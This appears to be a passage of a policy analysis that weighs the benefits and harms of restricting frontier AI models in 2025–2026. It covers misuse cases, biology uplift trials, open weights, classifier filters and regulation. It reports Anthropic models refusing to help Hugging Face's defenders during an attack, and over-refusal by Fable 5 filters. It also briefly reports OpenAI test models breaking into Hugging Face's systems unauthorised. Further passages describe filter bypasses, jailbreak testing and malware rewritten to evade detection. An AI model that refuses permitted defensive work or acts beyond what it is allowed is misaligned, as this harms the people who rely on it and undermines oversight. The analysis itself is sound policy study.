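AI developers see misuse that crime surveys would not record. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic stopped a Russian-linked espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operation also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters group broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, whose test flight appears to have failed.

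Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what misusers can do but not how often they do it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Anthropic scored each account for risk, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

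That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their score measures how worrying an account is, not how much damage it did. Nobody can work out a base rate from the 832 accounts without knowing the total number of malicious users or of all users. The company also cannot see what the same criminals would have managed without Claude.

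Officials are more confident that AI will make cyberattacks worse than they are about how much worse, and none of the following warnings includes an estimate of losses. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. In 2025 it added that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that exploit it. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away.

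The roughly $67 billion of yearly harm implied by Anterola and colleagues' calculation is not comparable to the $172 billion, so dividing the first by the second does not give a meaningful value ratio of about 0.4. The $67 billion is an estimate of worldwide damage from one very capable model if everyone could use it, while the $172 billion is what American consumers gain from all chatbots, most of which are much less capable of hacking.

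Both figures also omit the tail risk. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, notes that developers and government AI institutes now regard a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern. Such an attack is still hypothetical, so counts of past misuse don't include it.

### Whether models help novices with biology

Researchers measure this part of the harm with experiments, since they can't wait for an attack. They give one group of people an AI model and the internet, and another group the internet alone. The difference in results is called uplift.

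Early results were reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in the accuracy of their answers about creating a biological threat, too small to rule out chance. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, and experts found no significant difference between the plans written with a model and those written without one. Both experiments used models from 2023.

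*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study by Amazon, which collected attack plans from 527 people with a little scientific training. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some planned with the internet alone, some with an unreleased model, and some without the model on the first day and with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. Only radiological plans met that standard. After Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters, radiological plans no longer met it in a repeat test.

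Models help more with problems that people can solve entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

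In a real laboratory, the advantage almost disappeared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with minimal experience to work with or without AI models for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks represented the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

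Nine people in total completed those tasks, so the comparison has little power to detect a difference. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

A reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, makes the result less reassuring. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants in the AI group who attempted it as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, and that the others had often received bad advice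 from the models. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded, which suggests that inexperience with laboratory work was a smaller obstacle than the headline result implied. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about current ones.

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. A commentary on the laboratory trial, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. There is already some sign of this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at evading the screening of DNA orders. Attackers also differ from trial volunteers because they may have years to spend and more determination, but have to work in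 secret. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concedes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

Even a precise uplift figure would not give the harm *H*, because uplift is a ratio and the added harm also depends on how likely a pandemic was without the model. Inferring from a laboratory exercise that a model multiplies the chance of a man-made pandemic by 1.4 would be a large step. Even if that figure were right, and a pandemic would cost £1 trillion, the model would add £40 million a year to the expected harm if the yearly chance was 1 in 10,000 beforehand, and £400 million if it was 1 in 1,000. Gryphon's assessment of virus research had the same gap between relative and absolute risk.

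### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it, and uplift trials are one way to measure it. The idea became central to AI policy during the dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters are released so that anyone can run and alter them. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that many warnings about open models described harms that were already possible with a search engine or a closed model. They proposed that anyone assessing such a model should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what risk the model adds, assess how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They found that most existing research did not do this, and so could not show how much risk open models added.

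In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, used the same comparison in a report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out a need for restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

Developers have since used marginal risk in their own release decisions. Before publishing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI estimated how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level. Compared with other open models, the retrained version might slightly increase what people could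 do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, because a misuser can already download those models. The comparison with o3 does not, because o3 was available only through OpenAI, which could refuse requests and close accounts. The o3 comparison is better evidence that the absolute danger was limited.

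It is also hard to determine what misusers can already get. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts belonging to a platform that resold Claude access to virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve. The operator returned within days and began sending models with weaker safeguards the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Some of the use therefore shifted to other models almost immediately, though those models may have been less capable.

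*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm an open model will do, because users can weaken its safeguards by training it further. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, since nothing comparable would already be available.

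Another objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for considering what a model adds to the tools already available, including open models, because Microsoft's assessment then depends on how much risk other companies accept. If every developer limited each new model to adding 5% to the harm possible with models already on the market, 20 releases at that limit would raise the possible harm to 2.65 times its original level.

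The marginal comparison is still right for a company deciding alone, because withholding the twentieth model would not remove the other nineteen. A regulator who can bind all the developers should instead compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, or set a ceiling on the total risk. But if the baseline covers only some developers, it could block a model while equally dangerous ones from abroad remained on sale, and people who would have misused the blocked model would switch to those.

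### When one ability serves attackers and defenders

Finding software flaws is a clear example of a capability that both thieves and security testers want. Wider access therefore raises both harm (*H*) and benefit (*B*), and which rises faster depends on circumstances.

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, argued that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender using the same AI model have the same chance of finding each flaw, independently of each other. The attacker can use any flaw he finds that the defender has not fixed.

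| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes only half in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better models help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. If the defender finds flaws but manages to fix only half of them in time, better models keep helping the attacker, so the speed of repair can matter more than the power of the model.

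Wide access should therefore favour defenders when they own the code, can test it before release and can update every copy automatically, as the makers of web browsers do. It also helps if they use a model before attackers do. Two people using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender with a head start could remove most of what an attacker would later discover. The head start helps little if defenders take years to use it, as in Commey's calculation.

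Attackers gain more when the software runs on old hospital equipment or cheap home routers that nobody updates, and when the victims are small organisations without security staff. A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and use it against anyone who has not installed the update. Many attacks do not need a software flaw, so better tools for finding flaws do not prevent them. One ShinyHunters suspect, for example, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

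Attackers may also learn faster than defenders. The Russian-linked group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products could not. An attacker can test malware against any product on sale, while the defender sees the new malware only after the attack has begun. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. It bases this judgement on cases it selected, and it has a clearer view of attackers who misuse its models than of attacks that better-defended companies prevented.

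Withholding a model may also delay defenders more than attackers, as in Commey's baseline case. The case for restricting a hacking capability is strongest when attackers cannot easily get it elsewhere and defenders need a long time to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

### Open weights

A company that hosts a model can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't change the copies people have downloaded, and users can train the safeguards away. The share of the model's harm that a later restriction can remove, *a* in the formula, then falls almost to zero, whatever anyone learns about the model afterwards.

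A developer can do little about software on other people's computers, as a case in Anthropic's report shows. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the design work but did not affect the finished system, because it runs on local models.

The benefits of open weights come from the same lack of control. Researchers can inspect the model for hidden faults without the developer's permission. A hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. A company can adapt it to a language or trade that the developer ignored, and nobody can cut off access or raise the price. Some of these benefits also reduce harm, since security teams with small budgets get a tool they can use on confidential code.

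A calculation of benefit and harm can include irreversibility. Suppose publishing a model, rather than hosting it, is worth an extra £10 million a year to its users, but there is some chance that, a year after release, misusers will discover a use for it that does £200 million of harm a year. A host could block that use as soon as it appeared, at negligible cost, but nobody could block it in the published copies. Over five years, publication would bring £50 million of extra benefit and, if misusers discover the harmful use, £800 million of extra harm. Publication is worthwhile only if the chance of that discovery is below 1 in 16.

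If another developer would publish a comparable model two years after release anyway, the decision matters less. Publication then adds two years of benefit, worth £20 million, and in the bad case one year of harm, costing £200 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the bad case is below 1 in 10. The rival's model makes publication easier to justify, but less than a developer might expect, because it would also have given users most of the benefit.

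Evidence about both benefits and harms is weaker for open models. Anthropic can study 832 banned accounts, and OpenAI can count messages, because the requests pass through their servers. Nobody has an equivalent record of how people use downloaded models, so comparing published misuse reports would make open models look safer than they are. Comparing usage figures would also make them look less useful, since those figures leave out uses such as a hospital running a private copy.

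## Frontier models: the restrictions of 2025 and 2026 under the test

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it and for what. In 2025 developers used this control sparingly. Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4, released that May, blocked little beyond a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. The restrictions of 2026 were much broader, mainly because models had become very good at breaking into computers.

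| Decision | What it covered | Who kept access | Stated reason | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The whole model | About 50 organisations | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Everyone else went without it |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model | Vetted users of a less filtered version | Substantial help to attackers | Filters act in under 5% of sessions |
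| US export-control order, June | Fable 5 and the less filtered Mythos 5 | In effect, nobody | A reported way round the filters | All users lost access for nearly three weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | The most advanced hacking abilities | A small group of testers | OpenAI's first "Critical" rating for hacking | OpenAI expected false alarms but gave no rate |
| Anthropic's pause, November | General release of new frontier models | Customers keep existing models | Misuse filters below the necessary standard | No figure |

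### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. These organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage. Anthropic said it restricted access because the model had found thousands of serious unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and because similar abilities would soon spread to less careful actors.

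The harm this restriction prevented depends on how far ahead the model was. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw. It combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit development. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead.

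The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May, but Anthropic's free usage also funded a lot of extra searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

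This difference helps Anthropic's case. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, whereas attackers also need working exploits. If the model's main advance was in exploits, withholding it hindered attackers more than outside defenders, who could keep searching with older models. But exploits also help defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Anthony Grieco of the network company Cisco credits Mythos with helping experienced staff reduce false alarms, so they can concentrate on the most pressing risks.

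Estimates of how long rivals took to catch up vary. Five weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version for security teams, was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. In June Epoch AI judged the released Mythos much better than GPT-5.5 at exploits. It explained that some earlier comparisons had used a preliminary version of Mythos, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. In September OpenAI said that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them. The lead therefore probably lasted between five weeks and five months.

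Displacement depends on when an equally capable model becomes available without checks, which these comparisons don't measure. A criminal gains nothing from a rival model that is also open only to vetted users, as GPT-5.5-Cyber was.

Everyone outside the programme lost the model's help with ordinary programming and research as well as with security, because Anthropic had restricted the whole model to control one ability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limited to a few major technology companies. Those companies got the most attention, but the programme also included 40 other organisations. The independent developer Simon Willison, who was not a partner, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

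### Claude Fable 5 and its filters

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it is the same system as Mythos 5 but has classifiers, separate AI programs that check for possible misuse. When they detect a request about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead and the user is told. Anthropic released Mythos 5, without the hacking classifiers, to the Glasswing partners.

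Anthropic found that, with the filters, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. The restriction on hacking therefore stayed in place while the public gained most of the model's other abilities. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose a new model would bring £30 million a month more benefit than the old one, and criminals with unfiltered access would do an extra £20 million of harm a month for five months, until an equivalent model became freely available. Suppose also that a filter would stop all this harm but lose 5% of the extra benefit.

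| Policy over the five months | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model throughout | £100m | £150m | −£50m |
| Withhold it for two months, then release it with the filter | £100m | £64.5m | £35.5m |
| Release it with the filter at once | £100m | £7.5m | £92.5m |

On these figures, all of the gain comes from the filter. Withholding the model for a month loses £30 million of benefit to prevent £20 million of harm, so waiting for the filter would be worthwhile only if unfiltered access did more than £30 million of harm a month. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly Anthropic moved from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release. Under the test, that speed is justified only if the new filters work. Over 1,000 hours of testing in an outside competition found no universal jailbreak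 (a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities), although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic says the filters act in less than 5% of sessions and admits they are stricter than ideal. Since misuse is rare, nearly all of those sessions must have been legitimate, so the false-positive rate per session should be almost as high as the share of sessions in which the filters act.

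Outside testers met the filters much more often, according to results collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the AI newsletter *The Batch*. Artificial Analysis, which runs a mixed set of ten tests, saw the weaker model take over on about 8% of tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. None of these testers was trying to hurt anyone. Despite the 5% average, a biologist or security tester could hardly use the new model in their own field.

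Rerouting made the loss smaller than these rates suggest. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. Opus 4.8 had supplied about two in five of the correct answers, so a student would barely have noticed the filter. The loss is greater on work that the weaker model can't do. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks the filter rerouted, though the two sets of tasks were different.

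In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that critics compare Fable 5 with the wrong alternative. Anthropic would not have released the model without the filters, he says, so users would have had Opus 4.8 all the time instead of 5% of the time. That is the right comparison for judging the release, but a regulator asking whether the filters could be narrower should compare them with better filters.

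Mowshowitz also describes a safeguard on requests about building advanced AI models that Anthropic had hidden from users. Anthropic explained that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe for weaknesses and can be narrower, with few false positives. After complaints, it decided that this had been the wrong trade-off and made the safeguard visible. Secrecy helps with targeting, as Anderljung and Hazell's example of speed cameras showed, but here it kept honest customers from knowing when they were getting less than they had paid for.

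### The export-control order

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone.

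A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If that is right, the order prevented almost no harm, because anyone could have got the same help elsewhere, and it deprived legitimate users of all the benefit of two models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

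Nationality was also a poor way to target misuse, since the restriction would have cut off a hospital in Leeds but not an American criminal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

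The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine programming, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It says Fable 5's margin was much wider than in any earlier launch. A wider margin stops more harm (a higher *a*) but gives up more benefit (a higher *b*). Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many harmless requests fall inside the margin, which outsiders don't know.

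### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a similar approach in September. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but give its full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI would not name the others.

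In one evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate hacking requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so judging how well targeted the refusals are also requires the refusal rate for legitimate requests, which OpenAI did not announce. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be asked to review the flagged action, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops. The same false positive therefore does more harm to a business running an overnight job than to someone sitting at a screen.

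A refusal can also come in the middle of an emergency. In July, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. The defenders limited the loss by finding a substitute quickly, but criminals can download the same model.

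The test does not count that attack as misuse, because no person intended it. OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards partly to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions by itself, so counting only misuse would understate what the safeguards achieve.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as explaining that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also delayed its own staff's full use of one model.

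The pause is harder to assess than the earlier decisions because Anthropic has not published the standard or said how far the classifiers fall short of it. The classifiers may miss too much misuse or block too much legitimate work, though Amodei's wording suggests the former. While the pause lasts, customers lose the improvement of the new models over those already on sale, but they can go to a competitor if they want more. If misusers can do the same, the pause prevents little harm. Amodei hopes it will also influence other companies, which would add to its value, but nobody can yet measure that effect.

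In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) objects to asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, as if the risk were fixed. He thinks safeguards and testing determine the size of the risk, so the important question is how to build AI. This is a fair criticism of using the value ratio alone, but it is less of a problem for the full test, which compares the harm and benefit with and without a particular restriction.

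### Checking who the user is

Filters can't distinguish a thief from a security tester when both type the same words, but an identity check may. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that developers sort sensitive topics into categories and require different proof for each. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. Users who asked for laboratory protocols of moderate risk would have to prove their identity, and those who asked about the surface proteins of viruses would need a biosafety certificate. This approach, called tiered access, gives verified users abilities that the general public does not get.

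Suppose a filter stops 90% of misuse and 5% of legitimate use, which gives a targetedness ratio of 18. If verification then restores access for four-fifths of the blocked legitimate users, only 1% of legitimate use remains blocked. Some blocked misusers would also pass verification, using stolen credentials or a corrupt employer's help. If a tenth did, the filter would still stop 81% of misuse, and the ratio would rise to 81.

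Wybitul points out that a developer who requires verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse makes no honest user worse off. Requiring it for requests that models now answer would burden users more, but it would also hinder people who split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. He estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. The burden looks small by these figures, though almost all of it would fall on biologists.

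OpenAI and Anthropic now both have such programmes. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* aims to reduce friction for defenders, but still bars verified users from stealing data, making malware or testing systems without permission. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, and security professionals can apply for the one that suits their work.

The costs of identity checks fall mainly on privacy, access and competition:

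- A system that links names to requests can leak or become a tool of surveillance, as Wybitul acknowledges. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, for safety purposes only. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its private questions.
- Certificates that exist only in some countries shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere. Wybitul suggests manual approval for them, which is slow. A self-taught security researcher with no employer may have the same difficulty at home.
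- The developer decides which firms get a better tool than their competitors. Anthropic consults the US government before it widens access to Mythos 5, which adds a check but also gives one government influence over who may defend themselves with it. OpenAI has an interest in saying yes, since Forlini reports that it regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

### Whether restriction helps defenders or delays them

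The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that broad restrictions make everyone less safe. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before release. He adds that attackers can already use open models that are only months behind closed ones, with the safety training removed, and that they avoid closed models because the developers monitor use. He would make the best hacking abilities widely available in closed models and rely on monitoring and rapid response to stop abuse.

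Some of the evidence supports Saxe. A filter stopped Hugging Face's defenders, not its attackers, and the reseller that Anthropic banned in May moved within days to models with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking, so many attackers do use closed models. Saxe also says that skilled, well-funded teams can already break into any organisation they choose. If so, most of the added harm would come from less skilled attackers, whom a restriction hinders most. One early user of Mythos told Insurance Journal that it finds more with a weaker prompt than older models did, which would help these attackers.

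Toner accepts that restriction fails in the long run, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years. She therefore supports limited delay, such as keeping new models private for a time, to give society longer to prepare. In the earlier example, if defenders used the five months to fix enough software to cut the later harm from £20 million to £15 million a month, they would save £60 million over the following year, on top of the harm the delay itself prevented.

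The benefit of restricting a model disappears if defenders don't use the time it gives them. Anthropic expects that defending the world's software might take years, while AI abilities will advance substantially within months. A lead of five weeks to five months is long enough to repair browsers and operating systems, whose makers were among the first Glasswing partners, but not old hospital equipment. Toner concedes that the period may be too short if AI advances very quickly.

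OpenAI has argued for giving a wider group of defenders early access. Its April action plan, summarised in TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, would extend the trusted-access programme to federal, state and local government, companies that protect many customers, and smaller operators of critical infrastructure. This would reach some of the defenders who need the most time and at least partly meet Saxe's main objection. But when OpenAI introduced Astra in September, it began with a handful of testers, much as Anthropic had in April, and promised to widen access once it was confident in the safeguards.

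Saxe and Toner both expect capabilities to spread and want defenders to use them first. They differ on how many attackers a temporary restriction delays. A record of how quickly and how successfully banned users resume the same work elsewhere would be better evidence on that, but developers rarely see what happens after a ban.

### Whether the rules ask about benefits

Few current rules require anyone to compare benefit with harm. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Under the Commission's July 2025 code of practice for complying with the Act, developers decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and go ahead only if the model stays within it. This is a limit on harm, like those in aviation and nuclear power.

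When the Commission considers adding a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring or exam marking, it must take account of how large and likely the benefits are. That rule does not apply to general-purpose models. But if the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model, the order would have to be proportionate under general EU law, so a court reviewing it might consider the lost benefits.

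California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It focuses on catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It applies a version of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that is already public in a similar form. But it neither requires developers to estimate benefits nor specifies when they should withhold a model.

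New York's legislature came closer to the test in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have forbidden the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Under American chemicals law, the EPA once had to weigh costs and benefits to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

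The federal government has focused on capability. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), developers may then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before they release a model to other trusted partners.

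Company frameworks mostly work by thresholds too. OpenAI's applies to risks that are "net new", and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards however useful it is. In 2026 Anthropic dropped from its framework a promise to stop training if models crossed certain danger levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the world could become less safe. This displacement argument concerns how much harm a pause would prevent, not how much benefit would be lost.

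The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, encourages companies to accept outside evaluators, according to Amodei. A company could accept them without estimating how much its filters harm legitimate users. Evaluators who wanted to check that harm would need the filters' false-positive rates, which Anthropic and OpenAI have so far left out of their announcements.
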